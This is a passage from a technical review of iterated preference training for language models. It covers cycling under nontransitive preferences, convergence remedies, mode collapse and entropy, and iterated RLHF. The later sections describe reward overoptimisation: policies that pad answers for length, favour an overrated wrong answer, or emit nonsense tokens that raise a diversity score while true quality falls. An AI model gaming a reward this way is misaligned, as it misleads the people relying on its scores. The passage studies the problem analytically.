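The policy moves outward in every round unless the three scores are equal, because the product of the three shares falls. This product is largest when the shares are equal. Measured from 50%, the three scores in this table always add up to zero, so the three multipliers leave the product unchanged. The policy's average score against itself is exactly 50%, and the exponential function curves upwards, so the total of the multiplied shares exceeds 1 unless the scores are equal. The rescaling divides each share by this total, which lowers the product.

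The product stays constant only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and the policy then circles forever. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) prove a general result of this kind for a broad family of continuous-time rules in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*. If players can get from any combination of pure choices to any other through a series of changes that each benefit the player making them, no region smaller than the whole game attracts all the play that starts near it.

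The average of the policies gets much closer to equilibrium than the individual policies do. Over any stretch of rounds, the change in the log-odds of A against B equals β times the sum of the differences between their scores. If the policy goes around once and the odds return to their old values, those differences add up to zero. All three answers then score equally against the average policy of that loop, which is only possible at equilibrium. When the loop widens, the odds do not quite return, but averaging divides the leftover change by the number of rounds. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this result. The average converges whenever the rule's regret, its total shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

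An average of language models is awkward to deploy because a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the models' weights leaves only one model to store, but it gives a different policy because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself is close to equilibrium.

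### Regularisation and its price

The first remedy adds a pull towards a fixed reference policy. In the repeated IPO map, reference tracking below 1 does this. The KL penalty then splits into two parts, one for moving away from the current policy and one, with weight w = (1 − α)/β, for moving away from the fixed reference. At the fixed point,

log π = log π(ref) + P π / w

up to a constant. Only w appears in this equation, so the trainer can take smaller steps without changing the destination. With α = 0.5 and β = 8, the previous section's loop swings ever more widely, and w is 0.0625. With α = 0.875 and β = 2, w is the same, but a small departure now shrinks by 6% per round. For any positive w, a small enough β makes the balanced policy stable.

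However, the penalty also moves the equilibrium. Suppose the reference gives A 60% and B and C 20% each. With w = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about 40% A, 21% B and 39% C, and an opponent that always answers C beats it 55.5% of the time. Reducing w to 0.01 lowers that win rate to 50.4%, but it also makes the pull that stabilises the loop ten times weaker.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, compares new answers with answers pulled toward the initial policy. These come from a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies, which averages their log-probabilities. The developer has to store only those two models, not the versions in between.

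### Scoring answers against a later policy

The other remedies correct a delay in the plain rule, which scores answers against the policy as it stood before the update. An ideal rule would score them against the policy that the update is about to produce. The plain rule multiplies a small departure from balance by √(1 + β²a²/3), where a is the cycle's margin. The ideal rule would divide it by the same number, so the policy would spiral inward as fast as it spirals outward under the plain rule.

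The new policy is not available in advance, so the extragradient method estimates it with a trial step:

1. Update the current policy by the plain rule to get a trial policy.
2. Score all answers against the trial policy.
3. Return to the current policy and update it with these new scores.

In the example, the trial policy is the one computed above, with 59.3% A. A wins 47.1% of the time against it, B 39.7% and C 63.1%. Applying these scores to the original shares of 60%, 20% and 20% gives 57.3%, 16.5% and 26.3%. B's share falls less than it did in the trial policy, and A's falls more. The table shows both rules over three rounds. Balance is 27 times the product of the shares, which equals 1 at the equilibrium.

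| Round | Plain rule: A, B, C (%) | Balance | Extragradient: A, B, C (%) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 0.648 | 60.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 0.648 |
| 1 | 59.3, 15.6, 25.1 | 0.626 | 57.3, 16.5, 26.3 | 0.669 |
| 2 | 55.3, 12.5, 32.2 | 0.601 | 51.5, 14.8, 33.8 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 48.3, 10.7, 41.0 | 0.573 | 43.9, 14.6, 41.5 | 0.718 |

Both policies are still rotating from A towards C, and a plot of A's share alone would hardly distinguish them.

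Extragradient needs two sets of comparisons per update. Optimistic multiplicative weights needs only one, because it extrapolates each answer's next score from past scores. It uses twice the latest score minus the one before, so if a score rose by two points since the last round, it adds two more to the latest score.

A proximal-point method approaches the ideal rule more directly. It solves a regularised game around the current policy, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Moving the reference every round made the plain rule unstable, but here each stage ends at an equilibrium, where the answers are scored against the stage's own final policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible stability limitation in online IPO, a self-play version of IPO, and then adopts a proximal-point method.

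The growth factors near balance, for the 80% cycle and β = 2, compare the methods:

| Rule | Growth factor (size) | A small departure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.058 | doubles in 12 rounds |
| Regularised, w = 0.0625 | 0.941 | halves in 11 rounds |
| Extragradient | 0.946 | halves in 12 rounds |
| Optimistic | 0.928 | halves in 9 rounds |
| Proximal point, solved exactly | 0.945 | halves in 12 rounds |

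All five still rotate, so a run under any of the four remedies would oscillate, but the swings would shrink over time instead of growing.

### What the convergence theorems assume

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) combine extragradient steps with regularisation. They prove that the last policy's distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (1 − βw)^T over T updates. Making the regularisation weight w ten times smaller brings this equilibrium closer to the unregularised one but makes the guaranteed convergence about ten times slower. Noisy preference estimates do not change this rate, but they add an error term that roughly quadruples each time w is halved.

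The theorem covers a policy with a separate parameter for each answer, so it does not strictly apply to a neural network. Zhou and colleagues narrow this gap by avoiding an approximation that many earlier methods need. Those methods define the next policy as the exact minimum of some loss, which a network only approximates with a few gradient steps, and the errors accumulate from round to round. An EGPO update is equivalent to plain gradient steps on a version of the IPO loss, so it does not require minimizing a loss in each round.

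An optimistic rule can reach the original equilibrium without regularisation. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, after an initial "burn-in" period, the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The proof requires β times the largest margin to be below 1/2, which allows β up to 1.67 for the 80% cycle. The local limit calculated from the growth factors is 3.33. In the paper's simulation of a three-answer cycle, started close to one corner, the policy oscillates during the burn-in and then settles, so early swings don't prove that a run will fail to converge.

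The theorem's main assumption is that some equilibrium has full support, meaning it gives every answer a positive probability. Every answer then wins exactly half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. This is natural for rock-paper-scissors but unrealistic for text, because gibberish would have to do as well against the equilibrium policy as any sensible answer does. The theorem can at best describe competition among a prompt's good answers after the bad ones have been eliminated.

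The speed also depends on the probability of the rarest answer in the equilibrium. The guaranteed rate is proportional to the cube of that probability, so a drop from one third to 1% makes the rate about 37,000 times smaller if the other constants stay the same. Chen, Zhou and colleagues believe their bounds are loose. But Cai and colleagues cite a proof that the last iterate of this rule can be arbitrarily slow on some games, even with two choices per player, so no single rate can hold for every preference matrix.

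Cai and colleagues get around this by running the optimistic rule in the background and always playing the average of the background policies so far, which makes the average itself the last iterate. Because a win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities, the players in round t can calculate each answer's score against the newest background policy by taking t times its score against the current average and subtracting t − 1 times its score against the previous average. After T rounds, the policy in play is within a constant times log(d)/T of equilibrium, where d is the number of possible answers. The logarithm matters for language, where d can be enormous, because log(d) is only about 230 even when d is 10¹⁰⁰.

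For a language model, this reduction brings back the storage problem, since one network would have to reproduce the average of many. It also needs precise scores, because multiplying by t magnifies any sampling error t times. When players observe only the payoffs of the choices they make, the guaranteed convergence rate slows to roughly T^(−1/5), so halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds.

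These theorems mostly take the preference matrix as given, but a real trainer learns it from comparisons of sampled answers and learns nothing about answers that the policy never produces. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can greatly slow INPO, a popular method that updates the policy by self-play with a pull towards a fixed reference. The paper constructs a game in which the duality gap stays large until the number of samples reaches the order of exp(1/(4w)). That exponential is only 12 when w = 0.1, but when w = 0.01, INPO has a 90% chance of making no real progress in its first 1.8 billion samples.

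The proposed fix, ENPO, adds a loss term and a second policy to each round. The loss term makes the policy's own recent answers more likely, which keeps the new policy near the old one. The second policy, the explorer, then supplies answers on which the current policy and some alternative could still disagree most, given the data so far. ENPO's guarantee has no exponential dependence on 1/w. It assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly every intermediate update, and the number of samples it requires grows with the cube of the round number. It applies to a policy drawn at random from all rounds, or to the best of those policies, so it is not a last-iterate guarantee.

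### Experiments on trained models

Nan and colleagues tested a lighter version, DENPO, on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each and repeated every configuration three times. They compared it with INPO and with XPO, an exploratory form of DPO that assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. The table gives average win rates after the third round, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

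| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 36.4 |
| XPO | 47.1 | 45.3 |
| INPO, default step | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| INPO, step eight times larger | 30.2 | 17.7 |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| DENPO, step eight times larger | 58.3 | 55.1 |

DENPO has no advantage over INPO at the default step size. It beats the best INPO run by four to five points because it tolerates larger steps, which push INPO below the untrained model. This fits what the theory says about damping, but it is not evidence about cycles, because the training preferences came from a reward model that gives each answer a single score and so could not be cyclic. Something else must have made INPO fail. Nan and colleagues measured win rates and chat quality, and three rounds would be too few to reveal an oscillation anyway.

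INPO's default settings, which correspond to w = 0.0025 and β = 133, are also far from those in the small tables. If each round reached its optimum, an answer that wins 60% of comparisons would gain on one that wins 40% by a factor of about 400 billion in a single round, and even a cycle of 55% majorities would be unstable. One pass over the data at a low learning rate presumably stops far short of that optimum, so the nominal β is a poor guide to the growth factor of a real run. At w = 0.0025, the exponential bound requires around 10⁴³ samples, yet INPO improved the model substantially with 60,000 prompts. The bound describes the hardest games, in which the decisive answers are almost never sampled.

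Other experiments also do not show that a model reached an equilibrium or stopped circling one. Zhou and colleagues judge EGPO on language models by pairwise win rates. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply Nash-style self-play to the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and report better scores than earlier preference-based methods on several image metrics. Higher scores are encouraging, but they could come from better regularisation or fresher data rather than from convergence.

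Convergence is easiest to see in artificial games, where the equilibrium is known. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested games of 10 answers with policies stored as tables and games of 100 answers with small neural networks. Optimistic updates converged at a linear rate with the tables and outperformed the other methods with the networks. Regularised methods levelled off at a gap from the equilibrium set by their KL weight. Three methods that require solving an inner optimisation problem failed to converge when given ten gradient steps to solve it. The team lacked the computing resources to repeat the test on a language model.

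### Whether the equilibrium is a good target

A policy at the balanced equilibrium picks A, B or C at random, but for each of these there is another answer that 80% of people prefer. A user who receives A doesn't benefit from the chance that the model might have said B. Randomising protects a policy against an opponent that knows its habits and picks the answer that beats them, as a rival developer might on a public leaderboard, but ordinary users don't compete with the model in this way.

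The equilibrium shares also do not measure popularity. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60%. The equilibrium gives each answer a third. If A's majority over B grows to 90%, the equilibrium moves to one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, although nobody has changed their mind about C. B is now a worse choice, so C faces B, the only answer that beats it, less often. A trainer therefore needs good estimates of the size of each majority, as well as which answer wins. Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, proves a related limit for games with continuous choices. Comparisons that reveal only which option is better, and not by how much, can identify equilibria in which nobody randomises, but they cannot determine a player's regret, which much of the theory of convergence relies on.

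Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to the average in the definition because an answer that half of people love and half find harmful can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The regularised game still has a unique equilibrium, and extragradient steps reach it at a linear rate if the KL weight is large enough relative to the risk aversion. In their experiments, this improved safety win rates without a statistically significant loss in overall preference.

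Munos and colleagues defend the mixture as a fair response to disagreement. In their example with three answers, one group prefers the second answer to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and another prefers the third to the second. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the first and second answers 34% of the time each and the third 32% of the time. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the first answer. If the first group grew to just over a third, that policy would switch entirely to the second answer, while the equilibrium would barely change.

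The example compares the equilibrium with reward maximisation without a KL penalty. With the usual penalty, the reward-trained policy would not jump either, because the three rewards are almost equal and the policy would stay close to its reference. Its mix of answers would then come from the reference policy, regardless of the population's preferences. As the penalty weakens, the Nash policy approaches the mix set by those preferences, while the reward-trained policy concentrates on one answer.

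## Collapse onto a few answers under consistent preferences

When people's preferences agree with a ranking, they contain no cycles, so repeated training usually settles. It can still fail by settling on a policy that gives nearly everyone the same answer.

### Two answers

Take the two explanations of the blue sky again, with 80% of labellers preferring the plain one. This time the fixed reference policy gives each answer half of the time, and β = 1. If d is the log-odds of the preferred answer, repeated IPO follows

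d(t+1) = α d(t) + 0.3

and settles at d = 0.3/(1 − α). The table starts from an even split.

| Reference tracking α | Final log-odds | Preferred answer after 8 rounds | Preferred answer in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 85% | 95% |
| 1 | no limit | 92% | approaches 100% |

The labellers split 80 to 20 in every row and every round. Later rounds add no new information about these two answers, but the policy keeps changing because it carries over part of the last round's gain and adds the same 0.3 again. At α = 0.9, the loop in effect applies one preference ten times.

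For every α below 1, the loop is a contraction with a single fixed point, so both the 57% policy and the 95% policy would pass a stability test. The log-odds settle at 0.3/w, where w = (1 − α)/β is the pull towards the fixed reference. Making each round gentler therefore does not prevent concentration if w stays the same.

### Many ranked answers

Chen and colleagues prove a general collapse theorem for strongly transitive preferences, where the preference for a higher-ranked answer over a lower-ranked one never weakens as the gap between them grows. The theorem also requires each answer to do strictly better against at least one opponent than the answer ranked just below it does.

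With α = 1, the policy's entropy eventually falls in every round, and the best answer's share approaches 100%. With α below 1, every answer keeps some probability, because the log-odds between neighbours in the ranking can move only a limited distance from their reference values. For this case the theorem gives a lower bound on the best answer's final share:

1 − 1/(exp(x) − 1), where x = βλδ / (2(1 − α))

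Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest average lead that any answer has over the next-ranked answer, measured against opponents from the fixed source.

The printed bound gives no information at either end of the range of λ. At λ = 1, x is zero because the proof counts only opponents from the fixed source, and a fully on-policy loop has none. At λ = 0, x is zero because the proof multiplies the whole score difference by λ, which looks like a mistake because the update rule has no such factor. The two-answer loop concentrates equally at every λ, including both ends.

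Between the ends, the bound is very loose and is informative only when x exceeds 0.69. In the two-answer example with λ = 0.5, where the bound is tightest, x exceeds 0.69 only when β/(1 − α) exceeds 18.5. At that value, the preferred answer's actual share is already 99.6%.

The last step of the proof also drops the reference policy's own log-odds, so the bound can fail when the reference strongly favours a worse answer. For example, if the reference gives the preferred explanation only 1%, then with α = 0.9 and β = 1 that explanation's share settles at 17%, not 95%. When α is below 1, a fixed reference is applied in every round, so its log-odds stay in the fixed point at full strength. Chen and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because successive rounds dilute the influence of any fixed source, but this dilution applies to the starting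 policy and not to a fixed reference of this kind.

For Bradley-Terry preferences, a simpler argument gives the main conclusion. The higher of two adjacent answers in the ranking does better against every opponent, by at least some margin g. Each round adds at least βg to the log-odds of the higher answer over the lower one, so in the long run these log-odds exceed the reference's by at least g/w, whatever the value of λ.

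The on-policy share still matters when there are three or more answers, because it changes which opponents each answer faces. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and a poor answer C loses to A 99% of the time and to B 96% of the time. Comparisons with C hardly separate A from B, since both nearly always win. With a uniform reference, α = 0.9 and β = 1, the policy settles at 59% A and 41% B if all comparisons come from a fixed source that produces C 98% of the time. If all comparisons come from the current policy instead, C soon disappears from them, A and B mostly face each other, and A's share settles at 95%. Chen and colleagues prove a one-round version of this effect. When there are a few good answers and a long tail of bad ones, they show that sampling more from the top of the ranking widens the gaps among the good answers.

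On the 4,924 strongly transitive HelpSteer matrices, increasing either α or βλ sharply reduced the policy's average final entropy to nearly zero, compared with 1.39 for the uniform starting policy. This is unsurprising given the two-answer formula, under which even a 73% preference gives the better answer 99% of the probability when α = 0.95 and β = 1. The simulations confirm that collapse doesn't depend on a few unusual matrices, but they don't establish which values of α and β describe a real pipeline.

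### Equally good answers

Training on a fixed reward has the same tendency. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the odds between two answers are their reference odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / KL weight). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that this multiplier becomes extreme at low KL weights. With a weight of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The optimum is then itself collapsed, so a better optimiser would bring the model closer to collapse.

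If two answers have the same reward, the factor is 1 and they keep their reference odds. A correct answer that was rare in the reference policy therefore stays rare relative to a common one, and lowering the KL weight doesn't change this. GX-Chen and colleagues address this by adding a bonus to the reward of good but rare answers. Two good answers become equally likely when the bonus for the rarer one equals the KL weight times the logarithm of their reference odds, so an answer ten times rarer needs a bonus of about 2.3 times the KL weight. They report that this increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that generates molecules.

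Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training can also amplify differences between equally good answers. They study an idealised learner that has one adjustable score per answer and follows the gradient of its expected reward. An answer contributes to the gradient only when the policy samples it, so its score rises at a rate of p × a, where p is its probability and a is its advantage over the average reward. The log-odds of answer i against answer j therefore change at the rate

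p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

Suppose a policy gives one right answer 50% of the time, another right answer 30% and a wrong answer 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the more common one gains on the other at a rate of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the two right answers have probabilities of 78% and 21%. The advantages shrink as the wrong answer becomes rarer, so the rest of the collapse is much slower.

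Sinha and colleagues prove that collapse is inevitable only for the objective without a penalty, though they conclude that it is inevitable whatever the regularisation. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the odds between the two right answers the same as in the reference model. Gradient ascent should eventually return to those odds, although a real run with a low KL weight may end long before it does. The amplification also requires at least one worse answer. When all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero by their own equation and the probabilities don't change, yet they say that collapse happens in this case too.

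Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides an answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled group. This cancels the factor p, so the idealised learner converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. They added the correction to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions each, such as finding every causal graph that fits some observations. They compared it with ordinary GRPO and with FlowRL, which is also designed to match a distribution of rewards. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model found, averaged over five random seeds.

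| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean rules | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, and coverage is the right measure for such puzzles, but the method is sensitive to its settings. The 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and clipping threshold. The threshold sets a lower limit on the estimated share to prevent extreme rewards. Groups of four reached only 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO, and doubling the group size from 16 to 32 at the best threshold cut the result to 25.6%.

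In a search for drug-like molecules, the correction raised the number of distinct molecules with a reward above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580, using 10,000 evaluations in both cases. It also helped on a simple grid where two goals had equal rewards but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Ordinary GRPO ended with nearly all its samples at the goal with 35 paths, well above the 83% expected from choosing paths at random. The corrected version reached both goals about equally often, but it still used only a few of the paths to each.

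Probabilities proportional to rewards are a poor target when mediocre answers earn partial credit. If one excellent answer earns a reward of 1 and 99 mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the excellent answer ends up with a probability of about 9%. This problem did not arise in the puzzles because invalid solutions earned nothing.

### A sum and a poem

Someone who asks for 17 × 24 wants 408. A policy that moves from 408 half of the time to 408 every time has lost entropy by learning, so it would be a mistake to call this loss a fault. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the entropy of right answers from that of wrong ones. For a checker that marks every answer right or wrong, the total is exactly

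entropy of the verdict + P(right) × entropy among right answers + P(wrong) × entropy among wrong answers

Yu and colleagues then divide the entropy among right answers into variety of method and variety of wording. Suppose a problem has two valid methods and five equally likely wrong answers:

| Policy | Method 1 | Method 2 | Wrong | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.84 |
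| Errors removed, both methods kept | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| One method lost, some errors left | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.82 |
| One method only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The third policy has more total entropy than the second, so ranking by that measure would put it above the second, even though it is worse in every way that matters to the user.

Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems, running each of six variants of GRPO-style training once per model. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The two models trained with it still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the problems on the MATH500 test when giving their single most likely answer. The variants ranked differently by final entropy than by accuracy. At the end of all 12 runs, entropy per token was higher in failed answers than in successful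 ones, so part of the entropy that training removes does come from wrong answers.

These results support the objection that low entropy alone is no evidence of harm. But every endpoint for which the team could report a result had also lost some variety among correct methods. That matters when a user can make many attempts, since a model with one method will fail repeatedly on a problem that needs another. At the larger size, DAPO had the best single-answer score, 77.2%, but with 64 attempts per problem it solved 92.6%, while two other variants solved 94.8% and 94.0%. A gap of about two points, with one run per variant, is weak evidence, and Yu and colleagues call the link between retained methods and success over many attempts exploratory.

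Mazes make it easier to separate learning from a loss of diversity, because a corridor has one correct way forward while other places offer several. *BODHI* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning had significantly lower entropy in corridors, which is ordinary learning, but also explored fewer of the valid alternatives elsewhere. Without masking, the reinforcement-trained model was more accurate than one trained to imitate another model's solutions, but it did worse in a test that masked at most one move and left open a route about three steps longer.

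A poem has no equivalent of the corridor. If 55% of readers prefer rhyming poems to free verse, the ranking is consistent, but free verse is not an error for the other 45%. Repeated IPO handles this majority preference the same way as a factual answer. With w = 0.01 and a uniform reference, it settles at 99.3% rhyming poems, so the readers who prefer free verse almost never get it.

Inverse probability scaling alone would do little for the poem. In a group of 16 sampled poems, each text is probably unique, so its estimated share is one sixteenth. The correction then multiplies every reward by 16, and GRPO's standardisation cancels that factor. To make the correction useful, a developer would first have to decide which poems count as the same answer, for example by grouping them by form or theme, and that choice determines which kinds of variety training preserves.

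### Measuring collapse during training

Average reward cannot reveal this kind of collapse, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why scores for individual answers cannot either. Each answer from a collapsed policy may be good, so the collapse is visible only when someone compares many answers or tests a wide range of prompts.

In *Stability as a Liability*, Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of smooth training with poor output. They trained models on ordinary text, without reinforcement learning, and added a feedback controller that steadied the models' internal statistics. In one series with GPT-2, the share of high-frequency words in the output was 26.7% without the controller, 61.2% at low feedback strength and 100% at high strength. The training loss converged smoothly throughout.

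Meng and colleagues' theorem does not establish their conclusion that stable training itself causes collapse. It shows only that a well-fitted model puts nearly all its probability on texts like those in the training data, which would also be true of a model that reproduced the full variety of the data. Their experiment shows that one particular controller can ruin the generated text while the loss looks normal. That is reason enough to read samples, but it is little evidence about reinforcement learning.

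In reinforcement learning, the usual statistic is token entropy, the average uncertainty over the next word or word fragment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning runs, describes a search agent whose token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. The account attributes the drop to a feedback loop in which training reinforces the answers that win, so the policy samples fewer alternatives and is less likely to find a better one.

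To a first approximation, an update changes token entropy by minus the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their scores. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, raising the log-odds of the likelier one by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.018, and raising those of the rarer one by the same amount increases it about as much. Yu and colleagues found that this formula gave the right direction of change for 95.5% of pairs of successive checkpoints, excluding one failed run. The formula does not show whether a fall in entropy means the model has stopped making an error or stopped using a valid method.

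Besides preferences and rewards, GRPO's upper and lower limits on each update also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested both limits with three random seeds. The lower limit raised entropy and the upper limit reduced it, even when the rewards were random, so a fall in entropy does not necessarily mean that the model has learned what people prefer. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other proposed causes of collapse, including the model's architecture. It also proposes that random variation accumulates during training and gradually degrades the target distribution.

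### Remedies

Keeping a fixed reference is the simplest protection, but its guarantee is weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every answer a positive probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. However, the proof only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. With a KL weight of 0.01, an answer whose reward is lower by 1 has its odds divided by about 10⁴³, so no user could distinguish its probability from zero.

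Other methods act on entropy directly. Clip-Cov skips updates for a small set of tokens with very high covariance, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. In Yu and colleagues' runs, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy over five tests at the smaller model size, 27.75%, but ended with one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and had the best accuracy only at the larger size, 35.72%. The Clip-Cov run at that size broke down completely.

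*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an adaptive entropy bonus that strengthens whenever entropy drops below a floor. The floor can be the model's entropy before training, which was 0.3657 in that study. This method suits writing a poem better than computing a sum, because it also keeps the model from becoming certain when it should be.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, avoids a permanent bonus for this reason. It treats falling entropy as collapse only if the fall persists while the reward has stopped improving. The trainer then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This rule does not trigger while a policy is still learning the sum, but it would miss a policy that loses its range of poems while a reward model's scores keep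 rising.

Rewarding diversity can lead models to produce nonsense instead of more varied answers. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make simulated conversations between models more varied. The measured difference in meaning between conversations rose, but only because the models in each run repeated a different set of nonsensical tokens.

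## Retraining the reward model between rounds

The nonsense tokens that raised the measured diversity of simulated conversations are a case of overoptimisation, in which a reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Reward models fitted to human comparisons can be overoptimised too. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training on a fixed reward model usually improves true quality at first, but then quality often starts to fall. A common remedy is iterated RLHF, in which the developer collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers each round and retrains the reward model on them.

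### How fresh comparisons correct a reward model

Suppose the policy answers the question about the sky with the technical paragraph A 69.9% of the time, the plain paragraph B 30% of the time, and a confident but wrong answer C 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1.39 and −3. Among 1,000 comparisons of sampled answers, only about two compare C with A or B, so the reward model's training data contain almost no evidence about C. Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 6 because confident answers did well on other prompts.

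With β = 1 and the current policy as reference, one round raises C's share to 17.5%. The average learned reward rises from 0.42 to 1.77, while the average true reward falls from 0.41 to 0.20. Because the policy now produces C more often, about 289 of the next 1,000 comparisons are between C and a better answer. Labellers reject C in nearly all of them, which provides the data needed to correct the reward model's error. If the retrained reward model scores C correctly and training restarts from the original policy, C's share drops to 0.003%.

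The next batch of comparisons then contains almost no examples of C. A reward model retrained from scratch on that batch alone could overrate C again, and the loop would alternate:

| Comparisons used for retraining | C's share after rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Newest round only | 17.5%, 0.003%, 17.5%, 0.003% |
| All rounds so far | 17.5%, 0.003%, 0.003%, 0.003% |

This oscillation does not require cyclic preferences. It happens because the reward model forgets an error once the policy stops making it.

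Keeping old comparisons solves this problem, but it can also preserve an error. Suppose longer answers won 70% of 3,000 comparisons in earlier rounds, when the extra length was useful, but only 40% of the newest 1,000, because the policy has learned to pad. Longer answers still win 62.5% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model that cannot distinguish padding from content continues to reward length.

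The policy may also be too concentrated on C to benefit from a better reward model. If the first round had continued until C's share reached 99.9%, only about two in 1,000 new comparisons would include a better answer. Further training from this policy would rarely sample any other answer to reinforce, even if the new reward model scored every answer correctly.

### Lost rhymes and longer answers

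*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes an early example of a model losing something it had learned during repeated preference training. The team trained five successive versions, retraining the reward models as new human comparisons arrived. The team trained the early versions with rejection sampling, in which the policy generated several answers to each prompt and was then fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest.

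Through the third version, each model was trained only on answers from the version immediately before it. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming lines. The paper reports that adding the best answers from all earlier rounds fixed this, but it gives no figures. This suggests forgetting rather than a cycle, because the skill got worse once and recovered after the procedure changed, though the evidence is a qualitative judgment of one skill.

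The Llama 2 team also checked its reward models against a more general one trained on open-source preference data. It saw no divergence between them and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it. It did not report a run without the updates for comparison.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, studied repeated DPO in which the policy changes every round but PairRM, the model that ranks its answers, stays fixed. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model for a single round. The trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when the training pairs came from an existing dataset and 2,198, or 35% more, when the pairs came from the model itself. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%. Further rounds improved performance but made the length problem worse.

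Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss is the problem. Two answers from the same model tend to be alike, yet DPO pushes their probabilities apart. Their average similarity is 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs in the dataset. The modified loss requires a wider gap when the reference policy already favours the chosen answer and a narrower one when it does not. It also adds a term that keeps the chosen answer likely.

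Since longer texts usually have lower probabilities, the modification acts partly as a length penalty. The modified method achieved higher length-corrected win rates than SPPO, another iterative method, on all three base models compared. Its answers were shorter than SPPO's on Llama 3 but longer on Mistral and Gemma, so it did not reliably solve the length problem. If the loss causes that problem, retraining the reward model would not solve it either.

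### The AlpacaFarm experiment

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) systematically tested whether retraining the reward model eliminates overoptimisation, only postpones it, or causes different forms of it to recur in a cycle.

The study used AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions and accompanying models for simulating preference training. A "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters took the place of human labellers. The policy was a much smaller Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which the team had first fine-tuned on demonstrations. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

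1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences.
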